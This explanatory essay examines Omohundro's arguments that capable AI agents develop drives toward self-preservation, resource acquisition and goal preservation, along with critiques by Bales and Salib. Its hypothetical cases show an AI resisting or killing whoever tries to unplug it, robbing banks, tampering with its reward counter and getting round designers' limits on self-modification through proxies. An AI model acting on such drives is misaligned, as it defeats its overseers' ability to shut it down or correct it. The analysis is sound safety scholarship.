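# Rational-agent and evolutionary reasoning in the early arguments for AI drives

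## Omohundro's early papers on AI drives and the two kinds of explanation in them

A basic AI drive is a tendency, such as acquiring resources, that a capable artificial agent will show for most goals unless something in its goals counteracts it. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the idea in talks and papers between 2007 and 2014. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro claims that this robot will resist being unplugged, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't win games without power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a version of the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals share many of the goals they pursue as means.

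Omohundro uses two kinds of reasoning, often in neighbouring sentences. The optimality argument is that agents choosing well for their own goals will protect themselves and gather resources. The selection argument is that competition removes some agents from a population and multiplies others, so certain traits become common regardless of how any agent reasons.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, starts with roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. He then considers a chess robot that ranks possible futures by how much good chess it wins in them and chooses its actions by that ranking. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no chess and ranks very low, so the robot will act to keep itself running. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop the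 roboticist permanently, and murder is one of the options because the robot's goal attaches no penalty to it.

By the same reasoning, the robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, which is a loss by its present ranking. It would also want money to buy chess books and tutors, and computing power to run its algorithms. Omohundro ends with a chess player that breaks into computers and robs banks. In the introduction to the conference paper on the subject, Omohundro (2008) attributes such behaviour to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems" rather than to anything that programmers put in at the start.

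An ordinary chess program does not resist being switched off, and the argument does not imply that it would. It searches only through board positions, which contain no information about its power switch. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his 2008 conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) restricts the claim to sufficiently powerful systems. His explanation of why a system would clarify its goals assumes that it can model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. The goal must also depend on events far enough in the future. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro uses the example of the total number of games the program wins in a given future. A program that scored only the quality of its next move would gain nothing from having electricity the next day.

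How badly the robot behaves is a separate question from whether it has the tendency. Omohundro's most widely quoted line is that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary are likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, offers human beings as a counterexample, arguing that any agent with enough foresight will see that disregard for others works only until they retaliate. Waser also reports the reply of Fox and Shulman, who ask what happens if the AI is so powerful that humans cannot threaten it. He answers that many diverse agents do better in the end than one immense agent, so sociability eventually wins in any case, though he admits that this belief is far from a consensus. How much an agent loses by antagonising people depends on its strength relative to its neighbours, which the chess goal alone does not determine.

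### Utility, instrumental goals and drives

The theory behind the robot comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it means to choose consistently under uncertainty, and later writers extended their work to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities. An agent in this theory has two separate parts. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes it prefers. Its beliefs assign a probability to each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, averaged by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

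EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is the action, the sum runs over outcomes o, P is the agent's probability and U its utility. A rational agent, in Omohundro's sense, takes the action for which this figure is highest. He writes freely of what such systems want and feel, but for the argument these words need mean no more than that the system's way of choosing puts some actions above others.

To illustrate the unplugging case with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that its owner unplugs it before the first one. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 500 games. If resisting takes 10 games' worth of time and cuts the chance of unplugging to one in ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 990 = 891 games, so the robot resists. If resisting took 500 games' worth of time, its expected utility would be only 0.9 × 500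 = 450 games, and the robot would let its owner unplug it. The robot would also allow this if resisting took only 10 games' worth of time but its designers had written a 400-game penalty for resisting into its utility function, since the expected utility of resisting would then be 891 − 400 = 491 games.

Here, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the robot wants as a means to another goal. Omohundro calls an instrumental goal a drive when it arises from many different final goals. His definitions all allow exceptions. On his page for the 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and the 400-game penalty counteracts the robot's drive to stay on. In the Summit talk he adds that an agent whose top-level goals contradict a drive need not follow it, but that not following it has an economic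 cost. Because a drive in this sense is a default, one counterexample does not refute the claim that it exists.

Omohundro explains the word "drive" by saying that these subgoals appear in a wide variety of systems. This can mean that most of the goals one could write down would lead to them, or that most of the systems that actually exist will have them. The chess robot example supports the first reading, because it works just as well with theorem-proving or money-making in place of chess. It doesn't show which goals people will build into machines, or which machines will last.

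### The papers and their lists of drives

Omohundro presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007 and posted the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, on 5 October. He posted the shorter and better-known *The Basic AI Drives* on 30 November. IOS Press published it in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-08), and Omohundro gave a ten-minute version at the University of Memphis on 3 March.

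Two later papers restate the case for a wider audience. On 30 March 2012, Omohundro posted *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a chapter for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. That December, at an Oxford conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence, he gave a talk with the same title as his next paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). The paper's preprint dates from February 2013, and the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2014. In April 2014, Omohundro reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that it had become the most downloaded paper in the journal's history.

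The lists of drives vary from text to text.

| Text | Drives |
|---|---|
| 2007 talk and paper | Efficiency; self-preservation; resource acquisition; creativity |
| 2008 paper | Self-improvement; rationality; protecting the utility function; protecting the measurement of utility; self-protection; acquiring resources and using them efficiently |
| 2012 chapter, abstract | Self-protection; resource acquisition; replication; goal preservation; efficiency; self-improvement |
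| 2014 paper, preprint excerpt | Self-protection; resource acquisition; efficiency; self-improvement |

Omohundro derives the 2007 list by treating an agent as a device that turns resources into expected utility. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Efficiency means getting more utility from the same resources, and it leads to what he calls the resource balance principle. His example is the human body. If a little more space would do more good for the heart than for the lungs, the body gains by shifting space to the heart. In the best design, the last unit of space does equal good in both. He also applies the principle to computer memory, the size of blocks of code and the choice of which concepts get short words.

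Self-preservation covers both the agent's existence and its utility function, since an agent with an altered utility function will act in ways that are bad by the original one. Acquisition means obtaining more matter, energy and space, and Omohundro identifies it as the source of most of the frightening scenarios. Creativity is the search for new ways to raise utility. He suggests that music, love and poetry could arise from it, though he gives little argument for this in the talk.

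Omohundro's 2008 list omits creativity and separates the protection of goals from self-preservation. He also raises a new worry about how utility is measured. If the chess robot's goal is to maximise the number in an internal win counter, it can raise the number without playing. Omohundro compares this to laboratory rats that press a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refuse food. He argues that a goal that refers to games won in the world avoids the problem.

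More important for the argument, Omohundro changes the role of rationality between the two papers. In 2007 he treated it as the condition toward which self-improvement pushes every system, and derived the drives from it. In 2008 he lists the striving for rational behaviour as a drive alongside self-protection and acquisition. But his derivation of the chess robot's resistance starts from an agent that already chooses by expected utility. A drive toward rationality has to arise in an agent that does not yet fully choose that way, so it needs a separate argument.

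Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 lists of AI drives differ less in scope than the LessWrong Wiki's page *Basic AI drives* suggests. The page describes the 2007 list as applying to self-improving AIs and the 2008 list as applying to any sufficiently advanced system. But at the Summit, Omohundro said that any system acting rationally would want to improve itself, so his remarks applied to all AIs.

### What selection requires

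No rival appears in the story of the chess robot, apart from its opponents at the board and the man with his hand on the plug. Competition enters Omohundro's texts mainly as part of his account of why agents become rational, and he uses evolution there as a familiar process that needs no definition. Biologists usually state three conditions for it:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
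- Heredity: offspring, copies or successors resemble what they came from.
- Differential success: the differences affect how many successors each type leaves.

When all three hold, types with higher fitness (those that leave more copies or successors than other types) make up a growing share of the population. If two types start in equal numbers, and each member of the first leaves two successors per round while each member of the second leaves one, the first type outnumbers the second by about a thousand to one after ten rounds. The members don't need to reason or even have goals for this to happen.

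Omohundro comes closest to these conditions in a story about a male bird that mistook his reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a competitor. The car belonged to Omohundro's family, and the bird flew at the bumper for hours every day for a month. Omohundro remarks that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that spent their days attacking them would have left fewer offspring than males that ignored them. He makes variation and differential success explicit but leaves heredity implicit. Unless sons inherited their fathers' indifference to bumpers, the success of the better-adapted males would have no lasting effect on the population. Omohundro concludes that evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that actually occur, and this bird's ancestors had not encountered such bumpers.

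Selection can't explain the behavior of a system that doesn't meet these conditions. A single chess robot in a laboratory isn't part of a population of competing types, but the rational-agent argument that it would resist being unplugged still applies in full. Selection can act on a computer worm even though the worm doesn't weigh outcomes. If its copies vary and some variants spread faster, those variants will become the most common on the network.

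Omohundro lists replication among the drives in 2012 and again in the abstract of the 2014 paper. He derives it from an agent's choices, though it is easy to mistake for an evolutionary argument. An agent makes copies because they insure it against damage and may produce more utility together than one system could alone. Selection among the copies would begin only if they differed in ways that affected further copying, and an agent that guards its utility function has a reason to keep that function the same in its copies.

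Omohundro opens the 2014 abstract by attributing the rapid development of autonomous systems to military and economic pressures. These pressures act on human designers, who have motives to build systems that behave approximately rationally. A market selects among designs in the biologist's sense if later products inherit the features of those that sold well, but the designers' motives do not show that this happens.

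### Three questions

Omohundro's conclusion that capable AIs will tend to take resources runs together answers to three questions:

1. Why would an agent be rational, in the sense of choosing by expected utility?
2. Why would a rational agent want resources?
3. Why would agents that take resources become common?

Omohundro uses both evolutionary and rational-agent reasoning to explain why agents would become more rational. Rivals and natural selection put pressure on agents whose inconsistent preferences let others exploit them, and an agent that can rewrite itself has its own reason to remove such flaws. The argument from self-rewriting assumes that the agent can recognise a loss by its own standards and act to prevent it. The argument from selection doesn't need that assumption, but it does require the three conditions to hold.

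The optimality explanation covers why a rational agent would want resources. Omohundro argues that, for almost all goals, an agent can do better with more space, time, matter and free energy, and his argument does not depend on competitors. Later theorems about power-seeking in optimal agents make claims of this kind precise. Natural selection can fill a pond with bacteria that take up nutrients quickly, but this does not show that a bacterium takes them up as a means to something else it wants.

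The selection strand bears most directly on how common resource-taking agents become. If the three conditions hold and taking resources raises fitness, such agents will spread even if none of them calculates anything. The optimality strand supports a similar conclusion only if we also assume that most of the agents engineers build are rational and have goals that more resources would serve. Most agents will then tend to take resources, even without competition among them.

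## How rivals, evolution and self-modification are said to make agents rational

Omohundro derives the drives from an agent that already chooses by expected utility, and few AI systems start out that way. At the Singularity Summit Omohundro mentioned neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers, and claimed that self-improvement turns all of them into much the same kind of decision-maker. His argument brings together rivals, natural selection and self-modification, and it has six steps:

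1. An agent that does not choose by expected utility has vulnerabilities, which are flaws in its preferences or beliefs that make it lose resources with no benefit by its own lights.
2. Rivals can profit from these flaws, so they have a reason to look for them.
3. Agents that lose resources in this way do worse in markets and leave fewer offspring, so competition removes the flaws.
4. Competition removes only those flaws that already cost their owners something.
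5. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself will also look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and will remove those too.
6. Self-improving AIs therefore converge on choosing by expected utility, whatever design they started from.

If the argument works, rational agency is an attractor, a state toward which systems move from many different starting points. The systems become alike in how they choose, but their goals can still differ, so one may end up maximising chess wins and another money.

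### Costs in place of axioms

Economists had reached expected utility by a different route. Von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, Savage in 1954, and Anscombe and Aumann in 1963 began with axioms, which are conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a philosophical study of arguments like Omohundro's, uses a standard set of four. The options A, B and C may be certain outcomes or gambles:

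- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A among the prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

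Omohundro thought the axioms were a weak basis for predictions about machines. One can ask a person to agree to them, but an AI that developed in some complicated way may not obey them. He therefore restated the theorems in terms of what an agent loses by violating the axioms. In some situation, an agent that violates them will use up space, time, matter or free energy and get nothing it values in return, whether or not it accepts any principle of rationality.

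In its new form, the theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, so an agent that behaves otherwise has a vulnerability. But the agent may never meet a situation in which the vulnerability harms it, and it might not fix the vulnerability if it did. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast, lists the chess computer's supposed drives, including one to replace its goal with a utility function. The theorem alone doesn't imply that a chess computer would have this drive. Rivals, natural selection or the agent itself would have to move it toward maximizing expected utility.

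### Circular preferences and Dutch bets

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person drives around the bay using up time and energy, even though each leg of the trip takes him somewhere he prefers to the place he just left.

A trader can profit from the same flaw. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit for any swap it likes. It starts with A, and the trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, 3 units poorer. After ten rounds it has paid 30 units for the item it started with. No single swap looks like a mistake to the agent, and it can discover the loss only by adding up all three. An agent that ranked A first, B second and C third would pay at most 2 units,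 to move from C to B and from B to A, and would then decline further offers.

Omohundro considers choices under uncertainty much more important than choices between known outcomes. The probabilities may be objective, as in roulette, or people may have to estimate them, as in a horse race. Flaws in these choices take the form of what he calls Dutch bets, which the agent willingly accepts but which together lose it money whatever happens.

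Suppose an agent gives each of the two horses in a race a 60% chance of winning, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. It will pay 60 units for a ticket that returns 100 if the first horse wins, and 60 for the same kind of ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes in 120 and pays out 100, so the agent loses 20 whichever horse wins. If the agent gave each horse a 40% chance instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 80 and collect 100. Neither scheme works when the two probabilities add up to 100%.

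An agent can pass this test and still be badly wrong. If it gives a lame horse a 90% chance of winning and a healthy one 10%, it will lose money over a season, but no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss on any single race. The argument from Dutch bets therefore supports consistent beliefs but gives no reason to expect accurate ones.

### Gaps between exploitation and expected utility

The argument from the theorem succeeds only if every departure from expected utility exposes the agent to loss. Bales finds arguments of this kind in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay the penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny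 to remove a risk of 0.01% or less. This behaviour looks odd, but the agent does not face a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys protection from an outcome it wants to avoid.

Bales suggests that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might violate continuity in this way if it attached infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Such an AI would not be easy to exploit either. If a swindler promised it infinite value for £100, the AI would have to consider whether it could pursue infinite value better by using the £100 another way, since the swindler may be lying.

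Philosophers also dispute the argument for completeness. An agent may have no preference between a car and a boat without being indifferent between them. It may then swap the car for the boat, and the boat for the same car with a scratch on it, which leaves it with something worse than it had. But it can avoid this and keep its incomplete preferences by refusing anything worse than an item it has already given up. Bales reports Elliott Thornley's view that no exploitation argument for completeness works for advanced AI, but Bales suspects that one succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

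These gaps weaken the case for drives only to a limited extent. An agent that violates continuity has no evident reason to mind being unplugged any less. There are also formal models of agents that drop continuity, or both continuity and completeness, though Bales warns that these models constrain behaviour less and may therefore predict less.

The phrase "by its own lights" raises a more serious difficulty. In an example from Bales, an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences seem circular, but they may instead depend on the time. The agent may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. If so, it got what it wanted with each penny. Omohundro's driver may likewise enjoy driving. Any behaviour maximises some utility function,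 since one can always define a function that assigns positive value to the actions the agent took and zero to everything else. Bales concludes that we learn nothing about what an AI will do from hearing that it maximises expected utility, unless we also know something about its utility function and its probabilities.

The attractor claim therefore needs an assumption about goals. An agent that spends 30 units to end up where it started has wasted them if its goal is to maximise the total number of chess games it wins. But if the goal may be anything, no behaviour counts as a vulnerability, so self-improvement has nothing to remove. Bales thinks researchers might find suitable constraints on goals by studying current AI techniques, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

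### Competition and the flaws it removes

At the Memphis conference, Omohundro described how adversaries exploit people's irrationalities to take their money, so that economic life pushes people toward more rational behaviour. He argued that competing species also exploit one another's irrationalities, and that natural selection then tends to remove the irrational behaviour.

A gambler who keeps losing to a bookmaker may change his habits if he can recognise that he is losing. Natural selection can make exploitable preferences rarer even if no agent works out what is wrong with them. Suppose that half of a population has circular preferences, which its members pass on to their successors, and that traders exploit them. The exploited agents multiply by 0.9 in each generation, while the rest multiply by 1.0. After 20 generations, the exploited type has shrunk to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its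 original numbers, and its share of the population has fallen from 50% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 1), or about 11%. If there are no traders, both types multiply by 1.0 and the share stays at 50%.

The constant factor of 0.9 may overstate the case for selection, because it assumes that traders keep searching as victims become rare. If searching uses up resources, traders will eventually stop, and the remaining agents with circular preferences will survive.

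Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, explains human irrationality by arguing that the pressure to be rational depends on actual exploiters, such as predators. People are therefore very rational in situations that were common during human evolution and less so in others.

His example of a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper fits this account with one adjustment. The bumper was not a rival and gained nothing from the bird's efforts, so exploitation by a competitor is a special case. More generally, selection can act on any situation that occurs often enough and puts the animal at a disadvantage. Attacking intruders presumably served the bird's ancestors well because a real intruder, unlike a reflection, can be frightened into leaving.

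Omohundro defines a vulnerability by the agent's own values, but he measures the bird's failure in offspring, which is what natural selection responds to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that selection produced human beings by favouring genetic fitness, yet humans value food and sex above fitness itself. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile. Similarly, a perfectly consistent agent whose only goal was solitude would have no vulnerabilities under Omohundro's definition, but it would leave no offspring. Selection pushes agents toward maximising expected utility only where the resources they lose, judged by their own values, are also resources that they or their successors need in order to multiply.

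Company boards provide some evidence of how far competitive pressure makes agents rational in practice. Bales notes that they operate in ruthless commercial conditions and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences although each member is consistent. Omohundro had already remarked that conflict between rational parts often causes irrationality in the whole. Since majority voting has survived, Bales infers that its exploitability does little harm in practice, or that its benefits outweigh the harm. He makes a similar observation about democracies, whose preferences may change with each election.

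Bales also cites findings that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One explanation is that more intelligent creatures represent the world in more detail and have finer-grained preferences about it, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent. He doesn't treat either observation as decisive, but both count against the assumption that more pressure toward competence must make agents less exploitable.

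### Irrationality that pays

A flaw can also survive because it benefits its owner. One hypothesis about human self-deception is that people who believe their own exaggerations can mislead others without lying, and so avoid detection. Suppose that overrating its strength gives an individual 5% more offspring by impressing allies, but 2% fewer through fights it should have avoided. The trait will spread because selection acts on its combined effect, even though each lost fight is a waste by the individual's own standards.

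Self-deception makes an agent vulnerable in the strict sense if part of its mind keeps track of the truth. If one part gives an event a 90% probability and the other gives it 40%, a bookmaker who could bet against both parts would have a guaranteed profit. An overconfident agent whose probabilities are consistent is not vulnerable in this sense.

A defender of Omohundro can reply that an agent able to redesign itself would drop the false belief and become a better liar. But skilled lying gains the agent nothing against rivals who can inspect its beliefs, while an agent that really holds the false belief may still convince them.

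Omohundro describes a related case and credits it to Carl Shulman, whose comments led to additions to the 2008 paper. In a conflict, an agent may benefit from adding a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even at a loss to itself. It then lets its opponents see the change. Suppose a rival can take 10 units from the agent. If the agent retaliates, it loses 5 more units and the rival loses 20. An agent that cares only about its own units won't retaliate, because that would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 15. The rival can predict this, so it steals. If the agent values retribution at 8 units, retaliation is worth 8 − 5 = 3 to it, so it will retaliate. The rival now expects to end up 10 units worse off and leaves the agent alone.

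This agent still maximises expected utility under its new utility function, but by the standard of the old one it has acquired, for good reasons, a disposition to waste resources. Omohundro presents the case as an exception to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions, but it also bears on vulnerability. An observer who saw such an agent spend 5 units on revenge might mistake this disposition for a flaw that self-improvement would soon remove, even though self-improvement produced it.

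### Agents that repair themselves

Competition leaves many flaws in place, and Omohundro relies on self-improvement to remove them. He first argues that any sufficiently powerful AI will want to improve itself, because an improvement makes every later action more effective. If its designers try to prevent this, it may build a proxy with the new design, hire outside agents, or run improved code through an interpreter, leaving its own source code unchanged. He then argues that a self-improving AI will want to be rational, because it would otherwise waste money, energy, space, time or matter.

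To mend its circular preferences in the second stage, the agent must already be able to predict the sequence of swaps, count the missing 30 units as a loss, and use that judgement to decide what to do to its own code. An agent that considers one swap at a time will find nothing to repair. This account therefore explains how an agent that is already fairly rational might become more so, but it can't explain how a system with no foresight would acquire any.

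Even an agent with the required abilities may be unable to choose a repair. The agent in the trading example could delete its preference for C over A, which would leave a successor that ranks A first and ends up holding A. If it instead deleted its preference for A over B, the successor would end up with B, and if it deleted its preference for B over C, the successor would end up with C. The agent currently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its ranking of the repairs is circular too. Any of them may be better than losing 3 units a round for ever, but its preferences give it no way to choose among them. Selection doesn't require this choice, because any consistent variant that happens to arise can outlast the agents that traders exploit.

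Bales points out that, in the same situation, a successor that prefers A to C will pay to exchange C for A. Its maker prefers C to A, and so regards this payment as worse than pointless. Bales assumes that the maker cares about the outcome, whoever brings it about. On that assumption, a more consistent successor is not clearly better for its maker.

The agent could instead keep its preferences and adopt a rule against paying to get back an item it has given up, which would end its losses to the trader. Bales interprets the claim that agents will maximise expected utility as a claim about behaviour, so on his reading such a rule may count as progress toward rationality. Omohundro, however, expects the agent to end up with an explicit utility function and to guard it.

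Bales doubts that we should expect AIs to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. He instead considers all the effort that will go into making AI capable, including the work of human developers, the tendency of companies to keep and fund the more capable systems, and the use of AI to generate training data or find better training algorithms. He accepts that this effort will probably make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but denies that it will make them immune to exploitation.

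### When repair is worth the price

In Memphis, Omohundro attached a condition to the claim that a self-improving AI has an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities, which is that doing so "is not too expensive in terms of resources". Maximizing expected utility requires some such condition. Suppose that an agent would lose 30 units of utility if someone exploited a flaw, that the chance of this is 1%, and that repairing the flaw would use up 2 units. The expected loss is 0.3 units, so the agent does better to leave the flaw alone. If the chance of exploitation rises to 20%, the expected loss is 6 units and the agent does better to repair it.

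The agent has to spend resources searching for vulnerabilities. Omohundro discusses a similar problem in his Stanford talk, where he considers a system that thinks about how to act, then about how to think about it, and so on. He answers that the regress stops when acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. The same reasoning implies that the search for vulnerabilities stops before it is complete. This is hard to reconcile with his claim at the Summit that self-improving systems "will proactively consider all possibilities".

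Most of Bales's considerations concern the two sides of this calculation. Immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no value. For a flaw to harm the AI, other agents will usually have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit it. Consistent preferences also give no protection against force, fraud or superior knowledge of the stock market, so an adversary who can't exploit the AI's preferences can try one of these instead. Bales leaves open that AIs may be worse off than humans in one respect, because an adversary might get hold of their source code.

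Working on consistency, however, leaves an agent with less effort for other improvements, such as a better understanding of finance. Exact expected-utility calculations are also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. An agent can make them tractable by using a cruder picture of the world, but it will then miss things. It can also approximate the ideal, or keep to it only in common or dangerous situations.

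Suppose the consistent agents in the population example spend resources on checking their preferences and therefore multiply by 0.98 per generation instead of 1.0. If traders are always present, the share of agents with circular preferences still falls from 50% to about 15% in 20 generations. Without traders, it rises to about 60%. If traders are present in only one generation out of ten, agents with circular preferences multiply by 0.9 over those ten generations and consistent agents by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so the share with circular preferences grows.

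Bales judges that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He accepts a weaker claim, that exploitation pushes AI systems toward a closer approximation of expected utility, especially in likely situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This falls short of the claim that expected utility maximization is an attractor. Each further repair is less valuable as the remaining flaws become more obscure, and at some point a repair uses more resources than it saves. Different systems might therefore stop at different points short of the ideal, depending on their computing resources and their enemies.

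This weaker conclusion may be enough for the chess robot. To resist being unplugged, the robot has to compare a future with chess to one without it, and it can do that even if it is inconsistent about many smaller things. The weaker conclusion is a bigger problem for predictions that depend on exact maximisation.

### Successors with different goals

Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI would have reason to be cautious about improving itself even if doing so were technically easy. He starts from the usual argument that advanced AI endangers humans, which holds that it is hard to give a capable system the goals its makers intend, that high capability is compatible with almost any goal, and that a capable system with different goals will compete with its makers for resources. Salib argues that an AI considering a more capable successor is in the same position as the human makers.

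Salib illustrates this with an AI that makes paper clips. It could copy its objective into a stronger successor, but if that objective credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, the AI has created a competitor that will do better without it. It could avoid this by giving both systems one shared objective, or by retraining itself instead of building a second system. Even then, systems often learn a goal that only correlated with the objective during training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers moved the system to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A paper-clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal. If its improved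 successor discovers casting and comes to value that instead, the successor may make more clips and still be a disaster by the original AI's standards.

Omohundro anticipated part of this problem. He expects a system that guards its goals to study itself in detail and state those goals clearly before it changes anything. Salib doubts that it could, because in current machine learning the goals a system acquires are spread across billions of parameters, and an AI would have to identify them before it could pass them on intact. Both writers assume that the agent wants to preserve its goals, but they disagree about whether it can do so when it improves itself.

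This could stop an agent from repairing a flaw. Suppose the repair would gain the agent 30 units, but the retraining it requires has a 1% chance of producing a system with different goals. If the agent's future is worth 10,000 units by its present goals, the retraining carries an expected loss of 100 units, so a rational agent would keep the flaw.

In Salib's analysis, whether real AIs would reason this way depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving a successor their own goals. He considers all six possible orders. An AI that recognises the danger before it can transmit its goals will wait, while one that can transmit its goals first will improve itself without pause. Salib thinks waiting is more likely, because to improve itself deliberately an AI must already understand that it has goals and that a more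 capable system might have different ones. He expects the ability to transmit goals to come last, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. He therefore predicts that AIs will plateau at roughly human-level ability, at least if they have any say in it. People might push them past that level, and so could rivalry among AIs unless they coordinated, perhaps by showing one another their code.

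Salib's objection is strongest against large capability gains from further training. He regards faster hardware as a limited and relatively low-risk improvement. Removing one circular preference may also be a small change, if the AI can do it without disturbing anything else. Omohundro had in mind systems with formal models of their own programs, which could perhaps do this. If a system's preferences are spread through a trained network, a minor repair may carry some of the same risk as a major one.

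### Foresight in place of competitors

Omohundro's argument begins with agents that become more rational because someone takes their money or because their lineages die out, and ends with agents that correct themselves before either happens. A bird with the powers of his self-improving systems would have considered what might look like a rival without being one, and would have changed its response before it ever encountered a car. Similarly, an AI could notice that its probabilities add up to 120% even if no bookmaker existed to exploit the error.

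Self-modification greatly extends the argument because, unlike selection, it could work on a single AI in a laboratory with no competitors or offspring. But it replaces the three conditions for selection with others that are at least as demanding. The agent has to judge its future by a standard stable enough to reveal a loss, find the flaw responsible, and fix it with acceptable trade-offs and without changing its goals.

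Selection might produce agents that meet some of these conditions. Evolution produced human beings, who can see that a set of bets is bound to lose, although, as Omohundro observes, they can't change themselves at will. A market or a training process might favour AI systems that look ahead, and those systems might then make themselves more rational by changing their own code. But once an agent is removing flaws that have never harmed it, its growing rationality no longer depends on selection. It becomes more rational because that serves its goals, which is an optimality argument. Natural selection can explain at most where its ability to reason in this way came from.

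## Which resource drives follow from reasoning alone and which need competitors

Omohundro claims that an agent that chooses by expected utility, however it came to do so, will want more resources for almost any goal. His derivation would hold for an agent alone in the universe. Competitors enter his texts later, where they affect how fast and by what means the agent acquires resources, and sometimes the goal that the resources serve.

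### The derivation

Omohundro starts from the physical premise that an agent needs space, time, matter and free energy to compute or build. In 2012 he added that each of these can serve only one activity at a time, so an agent has to divide them among its tasks. Time and free energy matter most because an agent can't recover them once it has used them. An agent can often substitute one resource for another. For example, a program that stores the results of earlier calculations uses more space and less time, and a machine that moves slowly uses more time and less free energy.

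The next step is monotonicity, which means that the value an agent can achieve never falls as its resources grow. An agent with more resources can still do everything it could do before, because it can leave the surplus unused. Let F(R) be the set of plans the agent can carry out with resources R, and V(R) the expected utility of the best of them:

V(R) = max EU(a), over all plans a in F(R)

If R′ contains everything in R and something more, then F(R′) contains every plan in F(R), so V(R′) ≥ V(R). Omohundro had made the same point about software in his Stanford talk, where he said that a larger program size never hurts, though each further increase generally helps less.

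The agent will try to get more resources only if they make a better plan possible and the improvement outweighs the effort of getting them. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee this, since V(R′) may equal V(R). Suppose the chess robot can win 500 games with one computer, 750 with two, 880 with three and 940 with four. If acquiring each computer takes time in which it could have won 100 games, it will acquire the second and third, which add 250 and 130 games, but not the fourth, which adds only 60. If that time were enough to win only 10 games, it would acquire the fourth too. Omohundro's claim that almost every goal benefits from more resources is an observation about goals, which he supports with examples rather than a proof.

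None of these steps involves a rival. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro used adversaries to explain why agents become rational, but a few minutes later he derived resource acquisition in one sentence without them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the same reasoning into a mathematical model with only one agent. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to their final states. At each step the agent allots resources to regions, and the resources allotted to a region determine what it can do there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that preserves the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are the paper's example of an action that eventually makes up for the resources spent on it.

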